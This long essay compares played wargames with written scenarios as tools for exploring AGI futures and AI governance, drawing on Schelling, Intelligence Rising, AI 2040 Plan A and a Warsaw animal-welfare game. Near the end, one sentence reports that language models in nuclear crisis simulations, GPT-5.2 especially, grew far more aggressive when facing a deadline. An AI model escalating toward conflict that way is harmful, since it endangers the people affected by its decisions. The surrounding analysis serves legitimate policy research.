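Schelling granted that games hold people's attention, make them think faster and let them try out policies they would not yet propose seriously, but he saw no reason in principle why ordinary analysis could not reach the same insights. He thought games had one advantage that analysis could never match, and he put it as an "impossibility theorem" that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to him". Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw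 up a list of things that* (2020) quotes the passage at length.

The theorem is true almost by definition. It shows that authors cannot find all their own blind spots by thinking harder, but not that a game will reveal them, that only a game could, or that the moves players come up with are likely in reality. Players with the same training as the author may miss the same things.

Authors can get other people's ideas by circulating a draft instead of holding a game. Suppose that one informed person in 20 would think of a certain possibility. A team of five authors has a 77% chance of missing it, and a game with 12 players has a 54% chance. If the authors send their draft to 100 people, roughly as the AI 2027 team did, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.6%. If a game provided only extra minds, circulating a draft would usually be better.

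Schelling had already made a more specific argument in 1964, in an exchange of papers with Robert Levine and William Jones at RAND, which RAND later published as *Crisis games 27 years later* (1991). He defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision that do not know each other's plans. According to extracts on the blog A Horse of Peas (2007), he thought such a game could produce things that one person or team could not, such as misunderstandings, dares, and uncertainty about what the other side had already done. A hundred reviewers of a draft cannot produce them either, because each reviewer reads what the author has written about both sides.

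He also compared the problem to hiding a face in a drawing. The artist cannot tell how hard the face is to find, because the artist cannot stop seeing it. An author who invents a Chinese bluff has the same difficulty when deciding whether the American president sees through it. A game can at least show whether people who don't know about the bluff notice it.

### Moves the author would not have made up

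The best example of an unexpected move in the AGI exercises is probably the strike by vegan employees of an AI company in the Warsaw game. The animal campaigners who played thought of it because they had come looking for ways to help animals. Somebody writing a general AGI scenario would have had little reason to think of it, though a careful author could have reached the idea alone or by asking the same 19 people for suggestions.

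The players created only part of the episode, because the organisers introduced the event that made the strike fail. Sentient Futures concluded that moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode the campaigners' efforts.

Players can also surprise a designer by not doing what the designer expected. In an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, Schelling described the crisis games he joined in the early 1960s. He had expected it to be easy to create situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The designers of his first game wanted to study the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, because they expected the important decisions to happen there. Over many games, little happened at the headquarters, because the players rarely came close to using nuclear weapons. The organisers fed both sides false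 information to provoke them, but that rarely worked either.

A writer who shared the designers' expectations would have written the escalation, with no players to refuse it. This is better evidence for playing than the strike is, because the players did not do what the designers expected. Schelling thought they held back because senior American officials could not bring themselves to be reckless even in a game, and expected the Soviets to be just as cautious. Other players might have behaved differently.

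### Secret defection

The clearest incentive that players discover from inside a role is to cheat, as they often did on AI treaties in Intelligence Rising. But an author can work this out without playing. In AI 2040: Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, each assuming that the other will cheat as much as it can. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips. In an analysis that no player could do between turns, the team estimates that a country running a secret project on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

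The team also estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of success, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing the agreement and running a secret project even if the project failed.

Someone playing China would have a good chance of noticing this, because their task would be to do well for China, while the authors were trying to design an agreement that would hold. But the reader noticed it without playing, so taking a role is not the only way to see such incentives. A game also gives a rough idea of how often people cheat when they can do it in secret. How often they cheat depends on the rules, though, because a team in Intelligence Rising can win outright and has no reputation to protect afterwards.

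### Different endings from similar starts

The AI Futures Project's exercise is the best example of runs that start from much the same position but end differently. Their endings range from a world war to AI that does what humans intend. The two runs with a cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing are a weaker example, because the organisers changed the premise.

Played exercises have little advantage over written scenarios in producing variety, since a careful author could have written all of these endings. Many authors do write several. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, presents five futures, ranging from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion.

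An author can write five endings but cannot show that people's decisions would lead to any of them. Games could provide some of that evidence, but only if the organisers recorded which decision made one run turn out differently from another. The AI Futures Project has not published such a comparison for its exercise, in which the AI's goals also vary from run to run.

### People who have to decide together

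Schelling's interview also contains the best example of a group revealing something that a single planner would probably miss. The Western allies had agreed on a new crisis procedure with three stages and had fixed in advance what would happen in each. American, British, French and German players tested it in a game lasting about two and a half days. By the end, everybody agreed that the procedure had mainly shifted the argument from what to do next to which stage they were in. The players still used the same arguments as before.

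An author could have found this problem by checking the agreement for terms that could be disputed. But someone writing a scenario about the crisis would have had to decide when stage two began, which would have removed the problem from the story. The problem emerges when at least two people have conflicting interests in when stage two began.

Many proposals for governing AI set a threshold that triggers a pause or an inspection. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, even advisers on the same side disagreed about what counted as AGI. An agreement triggered by AGI would probably lead to a similar argument about whether anyone had reached it. AI 2027 includes a divided committee, but its members disagree about how to respond to the evidence, and its writers decide who wins.

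Other lessons from Schelling's games did not require a group. For example, players learned that speed often mattered more than scale, but a single planner with a map and a timetable could have worked out that a platoon able to reach the scene within 24 hours might achieve what would later take a company.

### Thirty-two paths

Suppose a story about AGI depends on five decisions with two options each, such as whether China steals a model and whether the United States takes over its leading company. That gives 2⁵, or 32, possible paths. A text with two endings, such as AI 2027, shows two of them, and CFG's five scenarios would show five. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising could show all 32, though at least 11 games would repeat a path that another game had taken.

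In practice, many more games would repeat a path. If all 32 paths were equally likely, 43 games would cover about 24 of them on average. But if four out of five groups choose the same option at each decision, about a third of the games will follow a single path, and the 43 games will cover only about 14 paths. With ten decisions there would be 1,024 paths, and neither writers nor players could cover more than a small part of them.

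Repeating an exercise is much more useful for finding out what people tend to choose at one decision point. If 34 of 43 comparable groups choose the same option, organisers can estimate that about 79% of such groups would do so, give or take 12 percentage points. The estimate is best for the first decision, which every group faces from the same position. By the fifth decision, there are 16 possible histories, with fewer than three groups for each on average. Organisers who want to study a late decision, such as whether to deploy a finished system, would therefore do better to start every group at that point than to play the whole story 43 times.

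At the end of the Cold War, RAND researchers tried to build a game they could run again with a key variable changed, so that they could compare the results. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes the design, which included a system for recording the play. A tendency is more convincing if it persists when the game changes. The Pentagon's games about Vietnam had different players, situations and designs, but their findings were remarkably consistent, according to War on the Rocks.

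Covering one path in detail, whether by playing it or writing it, can also make that path seem more likely than it is. In the 1964 exchange, Levine worried that participants would come to see the scenario they had played as probable, because it had become more real to them than the paths they had not explored. The AI Futures Project gives the same warning about writing, and mentions the psychological finding that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them.

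### What a text does better

Readers can check a written scenario line by line. In a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040, one reader reported a footnote that had the world economy growing by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. Taken literally, this would multiply the economy by a 1 followed by 200 zeros. The footnote's next sentence has average wealth rising about 200-fold, which suggests that the team meant 200 times, or roughly 70% growth a year for ten years. If a facilitator made the same mistake during a game, the players would probably not notice, and nobody could look it up later.

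Writers can also keep their quantities consistent, and readers can see how much depends on each one. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, AI Futures Project estimates that cutting computing power tenfold makes the rapid acceleration of AI research go six times slower. If a second tenfold cut has the same effect, a secret project with a hundredth of the usual computing power would go 36 times slower, and six months of progress would take 18 years. But the team's 80% confidence interval for the slowdown from each tenfold cut runs from 3.5 to 8, which means the project could need about six years or 32. An agreement that has to last a decade looks much safer if the project needs 32 years than if it needs six.

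Players also need numbers, such as how long a hidden data centre would take to catch up, but a facilitator usually has to supply them on the spot. One ruling may imply that the data centre can catch up within a year, and a later ruling that it would take ten years. The players will plan around whichever ruling they remember.

Publishing a scenario also puts its predictions on the public record. In April 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that events had been moving at roughly 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and that if this continued, AI companies would automate coding in 2028. In AI 2027, a superhuman coder arrives 24 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 37 months, until May 2028. Critics can hold the team to this forecast, whereas a player in a closed exercise can forget a spoken prediction by the next day.

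### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed that anyone with a policy proposal test it by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. The proposal fails if the story works only because somebody ignores their own incentives.

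The team gives an example from its work on AI 2040. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing this part, the team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. It went back and added an emergency programme to develop the technology earlier in the story, calling it "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American Covid vaccine programme. The team says this discovery also changed its current policy priorities.

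A group of players could have run into the same problem, and might find it more reliably than writers would, because the team playing China would refuse to sign. But the players would find it in the middle of the negotiations, with no way to start the research two years earlier. Writers can repair the gap more easily because they can go back and change earlier events.

The team does not claim that a plausible story in which a proposal works makes the proposal good. It compares the method to asking construction firms for blueprints, which do not win the contract but help to identify unrealistic bids. The team also admits that readers cannot tell from a scenario which parts its writers are sure of, because it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". It acknowledges too that working out the details can make writers overconfident about the parts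 they have skipped.

According to a footnote, the team values its tabletop exercise partly because players follow the incentives of their roles, so the resulting scenarios are "roughly in equilibrium". That claim is doubtful for a game with hidden moves. In an equilibrium, nobody would want to change their action after learning what everyone else did. In the invented turn about a stolen model, the players representing the American government would have wanted to call off their cyberattack once they learned Beijing had offered talks. Schelling valued games because they produce this kind of misunderstanding, and a writer who looks for an equilibrium will tend to remove it. One reader of the post objected that leaders such as Trump often act from ego or whim, so a story can be unrealistic because everyone in it is too sensible.

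### AI 2040: Plan A

AI 2040 is the longest application of the method so far. It gives the US government unusual foresight and has it make only good choices, but requires every other government to act on its own interests. China agrees to the deal partly because it also fears losing control and partly because it is behind in the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They let AI improve at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, when they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers use those systems to work out how to make more powerful AI safe, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team does not want the slowdown to last much longer, because treaties weaken over time and secret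 projects make progress. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a stress test cannot assume the political change on which the policy depends. He notes that Plan A's individual authors give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that they estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. The objection is sound if the scenario is meant to show that Washington might adopt the plan. It is weaker if the scenario is meant only to test whether the plan would hold together once adopted, and the work on chips and cheating is useful for that test.

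Another reader thought the scenario had missed an obvious move by the US government. If voters feared AI and disliked the companies, the government might simply take them over. Players familiar with Intelligence Rising, where governments often sought direct control, would probably have raised this. The writers could have got this branch from a game and then worked it out themselves.

The AI Futures Project wants the same process applied to rival plans, including an indefinite halt to frontier AI and a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The group argues that a plan is more likely to contain hidden contradictions if nobody has worked it through in detail.

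### A workshop in Ottawa

Organisers can also combine writing with group discussion without running a wargame. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the results.

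The organisers sent participants a background paper in advance and built the scenarios around three uncertainties: how fast AI improves by 2030, how well people can control it, and how many developers are close to the lead. They listed five possible speeds. With two levels of control and three patterns of competition, there would be 30 combinations. The workshop considered five scenarios, which the organisers had chosen because they illustrated neglected risks:

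- AI progress stalls.
- AI becomes advanced but stays short of AGI, and society depends on it in fragile ways.
- Two or more actors have superintelligence that they can control.
- One actor has superintelligence that it can control.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence.

The main scenarios existed before the discussion. Afterwards, Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted the background paper for publication, added the participants' recommendations and a summary of their discussion, and invited them to comment on a draft. One recommendation was that rival powers should consider agreeing on predictable steps for sabotage and retaliation, to reduce the risk of sudden escalation.

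This method gives authors the knowledge of people who would rarely write a scenario, and produces a text that outsiders can check. But the executive summary draws on both the discussion and earlier literature, so readers cannot always tell what the participants added. Testing the recommendation on sabotage would also require opposing players. Two governments could agree on every step in advance and then, like the allies in Schelling's game, argue about which step they had reached.

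## How rules, facilitators and players shape the results

Some patterns in game results come mainly from the rules or the facilitator's rulings, and these provide little evidence of how people would behave. Summaries of many games tend to attribute every pattern to the players. Intelligence Rising is the easiest exercise to examine for this problem, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the rule or game piece behind most of the patterns they report and openly discuss their own influence.

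### Where eight patterns came from

AI companies outpaced governments in most games, and the designers had built this into the rules based on historical precedent. Car regulation, for example, took roughly a century to bring deaths down, and social media went unregulated for more than a decade. These examples may justify the rule, but the 43 games played under it add no further support. The games can only show how players respond to the rule, and most government teams failed to keep up even though they were free to act early.

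No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The players made this choice themselves, but the victory conditions rewarded deploying a safe system and offered no reward for holding one back.

Sorting the other patterns takes some judgement, because most have more than one origin:

| Pattern | Main origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpaced governments | Rules | The designers made this happen unless governments acted early |
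| No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Players | The facilitator usually offered the choice, but victory conditions favoured deployment |
| Global stability fell sharply by the fourth turn | Rules | Unaddressed concerns and hostile acts lower the score, and each team has only two policy actions a turn |
| China nationalised companies more easily than the United States | Facilitator | Facilitators made American attempts pass extra checks and varied in how they resolved them |
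| Several teams reached RTAI on the final turn | Rules and facilitator | A public breakthrough let everyone catch up, and the facilitator sometimes introduced it |
| The Chinese government and company acted as one | Players | They planned together although nobody had told them to |
| Teams stole AI research | Players | Hacking was optional, but teams could do it in secret |
| New Republican presidents disrupted earlier agreements | Players | Dice decided the election, and players decided how the new president behaved |

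The patterns that players chose are the most informative, but they also depend on which actions the rules made attractive. If every hacking attempt had become public, the same players might have stolen less. The alliance between the two Chinese teams depends least on the rules, so it is good evidence of how these players, most of them European or American, imagine the relationship between Chinese companies and the state.

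### One broken agreement

In one online game of Intelligence Rising, the rules, the facilitator and the players all contributed to a broken treaty. The American and Chinese teams spent about six years of game time negotiating an agreement to stop most research that made AI more capable, with the US government policing Alphabet and the Chinese government policing Tencent. The American players expected this to halt the AI race, until the facilitator explained that companies nobody was playing would carry on.

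China was also close to winning the game through its lead in cyber power. To stop China, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons, which broke the agreement. Alphabet went further and openly pursued AGI. China attacked the company's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

The outside companies that kept the race going came from the facilitator, and China was approaching victory because of the rules. A one-line summary saying that the United States cheated on its own treaty would leave out both influences. One of the American players later wrote that another team's victory would have been better than everyone losing. The player had started to see this during the game but felt that acting on it would spoil a competitive game, and wished for a version that everyone could win together.

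The ending also helps explain why teams rarely wait. After China gained a decisive lead, it spent years checking the safety of its AI system before fully deploying it, which suggests that players will take their time when no rival can overtake them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that no team delayed, because China was following a cautious plan rather than holding back a finished system over an imminent danger.

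### Teams that nobody plays

The designers limited the game to two governments and two companies because other kinds of teams had rarely changed the outcome of the early free-form games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore think adding actors might make little difference, although they recommend a larger wargame with many more actors when resources allow.

The AGI × Animals wargame in Warsaw tested the weaker actors more fully. Sentient Futures gave the 19 players roles that suited their expertise, usually with two players to a role. In the opening scenario, China was introducing the Golden Wing Initiative, an AI system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa.

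The great powers began to override the campaigners in the first round, when the United States banned cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) by executive order, removing one of the movement's main hopes there. Large campaigns against Golden Wing in Africa had almost no effect on consumers, because the chicken was cheap and available. Later, the US government revoked or froze the charitable status of some animal groups, and major funders paused their support for animal rights organisations.

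This seems to support the designers of Intelligence Rising, but other events in the same game do not. When the European Union blocked Golden Wing chicken on regulatory grounds, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. When the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, China made a deal with the EU for chip components. The EU, a middle power, had changed how a superpower farmed animals and given it another source of parts for AI hardware. In a four-team game without an EU team, either move would happen only if the facilitator thought of it.

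The limited time also puts weaker actors at a disadvantage. A government can issue an order in one round, while a protest movement may need years to change public opinion. One Warsaw participant observed that normal campaigning strategies had no time to play out in the game. Another thought the players in the animal groups were badly underprepared. The campaigners' failure in the game is therefore only weak evidence that real campaigns would fail.

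Each missing team leaves a different gap:

- Start-ups appear in Intelligence Rising as sudden events, so the facilitator decides when a small company makes a breakthrough. A start-up team could choose whether to sell itself to a giant, publish its work or move abroad.
- Taiwan is something for other teams to blockade or invade. Someone playing its government might bargain over chip exports or threaten to disable the factories before an invasion.
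- The public mainly affects the game through elections and the stability score. The facilitators report that AI decided American presidential elections in only a few games, near the end, and conclude that populations are slow to adapt. But nobody was playing the voters, so this conclusion depends heavily on the facilitators' own view of voters.

Each extra team adds negotiations and moves that must fit into a half-hour turn. Instead of adding a team, organisers could replace one of the usual four in some games. For example, an EU team could take the place of the Chinese company, and the Chinese government could control that company's research.

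### Who the players were

The players in the 43 games were a narrow group. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 21 games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight were fully remote. Players tended to be younger, wealthier and better educated than average, and groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth.

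At least 39 of the 43 games also included players with some expert knowledge of AI. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so, and in a further 14, at least a couple of players were working or training in these fields.

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes AI risk very seriously. Conference games had 20 to 60 participants, while the others usually had 8 to 12, so conference-goers made up somewhere between a fifth and a half of all players. The community's influence probably extended further, since word-of-mouth recruitment also tended to reach groups interested in AI risk.

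These backgrounds could bias the results in either direction. People who worry about AI should be more willing than most to delay an unsafe system, which makes it more striking that none of them did. But they are also more likely to believe that the first state to build RTAI could dominate the rest, which gives them a reason to hurry. Players who expected the technology to spread slowly might have been less afraid of coming second. The facilitators say that teams championing AI safety may have been expressing players' personal views or cynically trying to gain soft power.

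Players' beliefs also limited which futures they would accept. They often objected that a single company could not become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators were unsure whether this was good judgement or a lack of imagination, and pointed to the East India Company as a precedent. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the leading company sometimes ends up with the power. The difference may come from the players or the rules, and nobody has tested this by running both games with the same group.

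A player's role can also change how they read the facts. Avin and colleagues cite Cyert, March and Starbuck, who found that people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role, and Babcock and colleagues, who found that players in different roles interpreted the same briefing differently. This effect is useful for studying how a defence minister might misread a rival, but it is a problem if organisers treat what players say about AI as expert opinion. Avin and colleagues recommend larger and more diverse groups. They also cite research by Duke and Geurts showing that role-play in politics can reduce groupthink, where people discuss only the options that are easy to carry out or politically convenient.

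### Playing China and playing the other party

None of the 43 games took place in China, so Western players' ideas about Beijing probably influenced most of the games' cautious Chinese governments. Some players may also have wanted to avoid playing a stereotypical villain.

Even careful role-play can leave out what drives a real government. In the game with the broken treaty, the person playing China made public promises about safety while secretly building up cyber power. The player thought this was roughly how China acts abroad, but guessed that real Chinese politicians care more about keeping their positions at home. Intelligence Rising gives the Chinese team no rivals within the Communist Party, so the player had no such position to protect.

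Knowing a country well does not solve the problem, since even American players struggled to switch between presidents of different parties. After the broken-treaty game, one American player was unsure whether they had been imitating a Kamala Harris administration or playing an altruist who had infiltrated the government, and thought they had alternated between the two.

The facilitators treat the wide variation in how players portrayed Republican presidents as a sign that nobody knows how such a president would act. The variation could equally come from differences in the players' politics or acting ability. Organisers could separate these explanations by asking each player to write down what they expect a particular president to do in a given situation, then having several groups play it out. If the written forecasts agree but the performances differ, the variation comes from the acting.

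### The same people designed, ran and described the games

The three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the study, acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions, both openly and unintentionally. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks. Clients paid for 22 of the 43 games. The facilitators usually received a fixed fee for those, though they often worked for free.

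Avin and colleagues, the designers, wrote in 2020 that results in the free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They tried to correct for this by keeping up with AI research and by ending each game with a debrief. In the debrief, the facilitator revealed all secret information, and players recorded any disagreements with how the facilitator had resolved their actions.

A debrief works best on rulings that surprise the players. If the facilitator rules that a hacking operation succeeds, and everyone in the room thinks AI companies are easy to hack, nobody will object. Players with similar backgrounds to the facilitator are therefore a weak check on the facilitator's assumptions.

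The written records also have gaps. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had facilitators' forms for 17 of the 43 games and reports to clients for about a quarter, though the two sets may overlap. For at least a third of the games, the facilitators therefore had neither kind of record to consult. The forms covered eleven themes chosen in advance, including military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. This makes the forms easier to compare, but a facilitator may overlook anything not on the list.

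People also remember exciting games more easily. The facilitator of the broken-treaty game called it the most interesting and entertaining he had run since the game moved online. A game in which four teams signed a dull but effective treaty might matter more to a policymaker, but it would be easier to forget.

Poor records are a common problem in wargaming. Gruetzemacher and colleagues complain that much knowledge of the method stays inside the military universities and think tanks that use it, and that the field has no authoritative review of its techniques. John Curry describes professional wargaming as "a flawed but useful tool" in the title of an article they cite on its value. Robert McNamara and Curtis LeMay dismissed the Pentagon's SIGMA games on Vietnam as biased, and officials who dislike the results of an AGI game can say the same. Organisers can answer them more convincingly if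 outsiders can inspect the rulings.

### What zero delays in 43 games would show

The finding that no team delayed deployment in 43 games would rule out delay rates above roughly 7% with 95% confidence if every game offered one clear chance to delay, the games were independent, and each team had the same probability, *p*, of taking that chance. The probability of no delays would then be (1 − *p*)⁴³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 6.7%. Dividing 3 by the number of games gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

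However, the games were not independent. The same three people ran all of them, shared lessons and probably offered the choice in similar ways. Many of the players came from overlapping communities. If the games fell into three equal groups, one for each facilitator, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the 43 games would provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones. The upper limit would then rise to about 15%.

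The number of games in which a team faced the choice is also unknown, but it was below 43. The limit changes as follows, if the games are independent:

| Games in which a team faced the choice | Highest delay rate compatible with no delays |
|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 17 | 16.2% |

The last row shows what the 17 games with forms could establish if all of them had clearly recorded the choice. Some games had several teams ready to deploy, which would add decisions, but those decisions would not be independent if the teams could see each other racing.

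Even 7% would be a limit only on how often players like these delay under these victory conditions. A company with shareholders, a regulator and another product to sell faces a different choice, and more games under the same rules would not measure how often it would delay.

### The last turn and the clock

Players of Intelligence Rising know roughly when the session will end. According to CSER, games often cover 10 to 14 years in five to seven turns. As the end approaches, players have less reason to keep a promise, because the other teams will soon be unable to punish them for breaking it.

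An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two governments each gain 3 points a turn while both keep an agreement. If one cheats, it gains 5 points that turn, but the agreement collapses and each side gets 1 point on each later turn. With five turns left, a government earns 15 points by keeping the agreement to the end and 9 by cheating immediately. On the last turn, it earns 3 points by keeping the agreement and 5 by cheating.

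If both sides know which turn is last, each expects the other to cheat on it. Restraint on the second-to-last turn therefore earns no future reward, so both have a reason to cheat on that turn too, and the same argument applies to every earlier turn. Real players rarely reason all the way back to the first turn, but talks and agreements in Intelligence Rising often broke down in the final minutes.

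Now suppose every turn has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so nobody knows when the game will end. On average, there are always five turns left, including the current one. Keeping the agreement is still worth an average of 15 points and cheating 9, but a team never reaches a turn when it can safely cheat. The language models in Kenneth Payne's nuclear crisis games also behaved differently when they faced a deadline, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive.

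A real AI race might have something like a last turn. If RTAI gives its owner a permanent advantage, nobody can punish the owner afterwards, and governments that believe this may behave much like the players. But real leaders would not know in advance when the last turn would come. They also have to live with the results, and may expect to deal with the same foreign leaders on trade or nuclear weapons for years.

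Time pressure causes mistakes as well as cheating. When a half-hour turn covers two years, each minute of play represents about 24 days. In the broken-treaty game, one of the American players had about two minutes to act when Alphabet began pursuing AGI, and could not think of a response in time. Those two minutes represented about seven weeks, in which a real government could have called in lawyers, sent inspectors to the company or telephoned Beijing.

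An earlier mistake in the same game was even less realistic. While copying a revised draft of the treaty, the player representing China left out a promise not to hack other countries. The American player signed in a hurry and did not notice. Government lawyers would almost certainly have found the missing clause. A real crisis can also force people to decide in minutes, but players in a game rush nearly every decision, including those that would normally take months.

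Losing has no real consequences for players, and many of them came partly to enjoy themselves. The designers also encourage some of the drama. They made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and they wanted teams to compete for scarce talent because they thought tension makes players more creative. This is good for finding possibilities that nobody had considered. But if organisers set out to produce surprising events, the number of such events in their games is weak evidence of how often to expect them in reality.

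### Changed minds

Intelligence Rising is meant to persuade as well as explore. CSER lists its first purpose as making RTAI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy teams in governments and companies and to students of AI governance. The second is to teach these audiences lessons from AI governance research, and the third is to study how they think. *Lara Mani*, CSaP's profile of a CSER researcher who helped develop the online version, describes her work as finding out which methods raise awareness of global catastrophic risks. It says she has used role-playing games to make people more aware of the importance of AI safety.

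The facilitators think that playing the game makes it easier to talk about transformative AI in professional settings where the subject might otherwise seem too speculative. But they acknowledge that this is only an impression they formed during and just after the games.

The surveys of players before and after games should provide better evidence. The preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues mentions a forthcoming evaluation by Mani and others, but nobody appears to have published results, so the size and duration of the effect are unknown. Evaluations of educational games about climate change and natural hazards most often report that players know more and feel more capable, but few measure whether players behave differently.

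A before-and-after survey would also need a comparison group, because people who spend four hours discussing AI may become more worried whether or not they play a game. To test whether the role-play has any effect of its own, the organisers could give half of the volunteers a written scenario and a discussion of the same length, then survey everyone again six months later.

Even a large and lasting change in players' expectations would not be evidence about the future of AI. Suppose 70% of players leave expecting RTAI sooner than they did before. The game's chart of technologies advances at the same pace whether real RTAI is five years away or 50, so the game would probably persuade about 70% of players in either case. Their change of mind therefore gives no reason to believe that RTAI will arrive sooner.

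Sentient Futures set its Warsaw game in 2029 and announced the arrival of AGI after the second of four rounds. One participant concluded that the animal movement had a rapidly closing window in which to influence the future, and another that it should concentrate on what would work in the next five years. They may be right, but the organisers' timeline had created much of the urgency that the players felt.

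In that game's story, a donor tried to assassinate the US president. The day after the game, an assassin killed the political activist Charlie Kirk. The organisers cite this as a reason that seemingly outrageous events came to feel less implausible. The killing shows that political violence happens, but it had no connection to animal welfare or AI, so it does little to support the rest of the story.

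The same doubt applies to the facilitators of Intelligence Rising. They became more worried about war after watching dozens of games they had designed, often with dice odds they set themselves. Some of that change may be justified, because they saw players respond to incentives in ways they had not expected. But they would need to separate what they learned from the players from results that the rules repeatedly produced.

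### Testing each influence separately

Organisers could study the facilitator's influence without running new games by giving descriptions of 100 past moves to facilitators with different backgrounds and asking each to estimate every move's chance of success. If a Chinese security scholar and an AI researcher both give a cyberattack about a 60% chance, the original ruling probably did not depend much on who made it. If one gives 20% and the other 80%, any finding that depends on cyberattacks needs a warning.

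Changing facilitators in live games would help too, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they are trying to recruit a wider range of people. They also want other teams, ideally in other parts of the world, to develop their own AI games and compare lessons. A separate team that wrote its own rules would provide a stronger test than a new facilitator who learned the game from the old ones and used the same technology chart.

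The rules are just as easy to vary. To test the no-delay finding, organisers could start 40 groups from the same final turn, with one team in each group holding a finished but possibly unsafe system. Half the groups would play under the usual victory conditions. The other half could also win by keeping the world safe for another ten years, and would not know when the game would end. If no team delayed under the usual rules and five of the 20 delayed under the new ones, a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the rules had no effect. At an hour each, the sessions would take 40 hours, compared with almost 200 hours of play for the original study. Organisers would need a second experiment to tell whether the new victory condition or the hidden ending caused the difference.

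The designers left the newer games, which include the policy tree, out of the study, but could use them for some comparison. Counts from both versions could show whether governments still fell behind with the policy tree, although the players and dates would also differ.

To make such comparisons possible for outsiders, organisers would have to publish a log of each run. For every important move, it should contain:

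- what the team tried to do and the reason it gave at the time;
- what the team knew, and which moves the others were keeping secret;
- the odds the facilitator set, the dice roll and the result;
- any objection that players raised in the debrief.

Organisers could remove names from published game logs but keep the players' nationality, profession and previous experience of the game. Some officials and company staff would refuse to play if the log were published, so organisers might need to keep those games separate or delay publication.

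Finally, before the game begins, the designer, the facilitator and the players should each write down what they expect to happen. If the designer gives a treaty a 90% chance of collapsing and it collapses in nine games out of ten, the games may only be repeating the designer's beliefs. A treaty that survives in most games, against everyone's forecast, deserves more attention. The players' forecasts would also show when they acted against their own expectations to make the game more exciting or to win.

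Sentient Futures has published the Warsaw game's starting scenario, instructions, preparation pack and feedback form, which makes it easier for another group to replay the game with experienced diplomats as the great powers, or with the announcement of AGI delayed until the last round. If the organisers run it again, they plan to require more of the players' actions to concern animals instead of the AI race.
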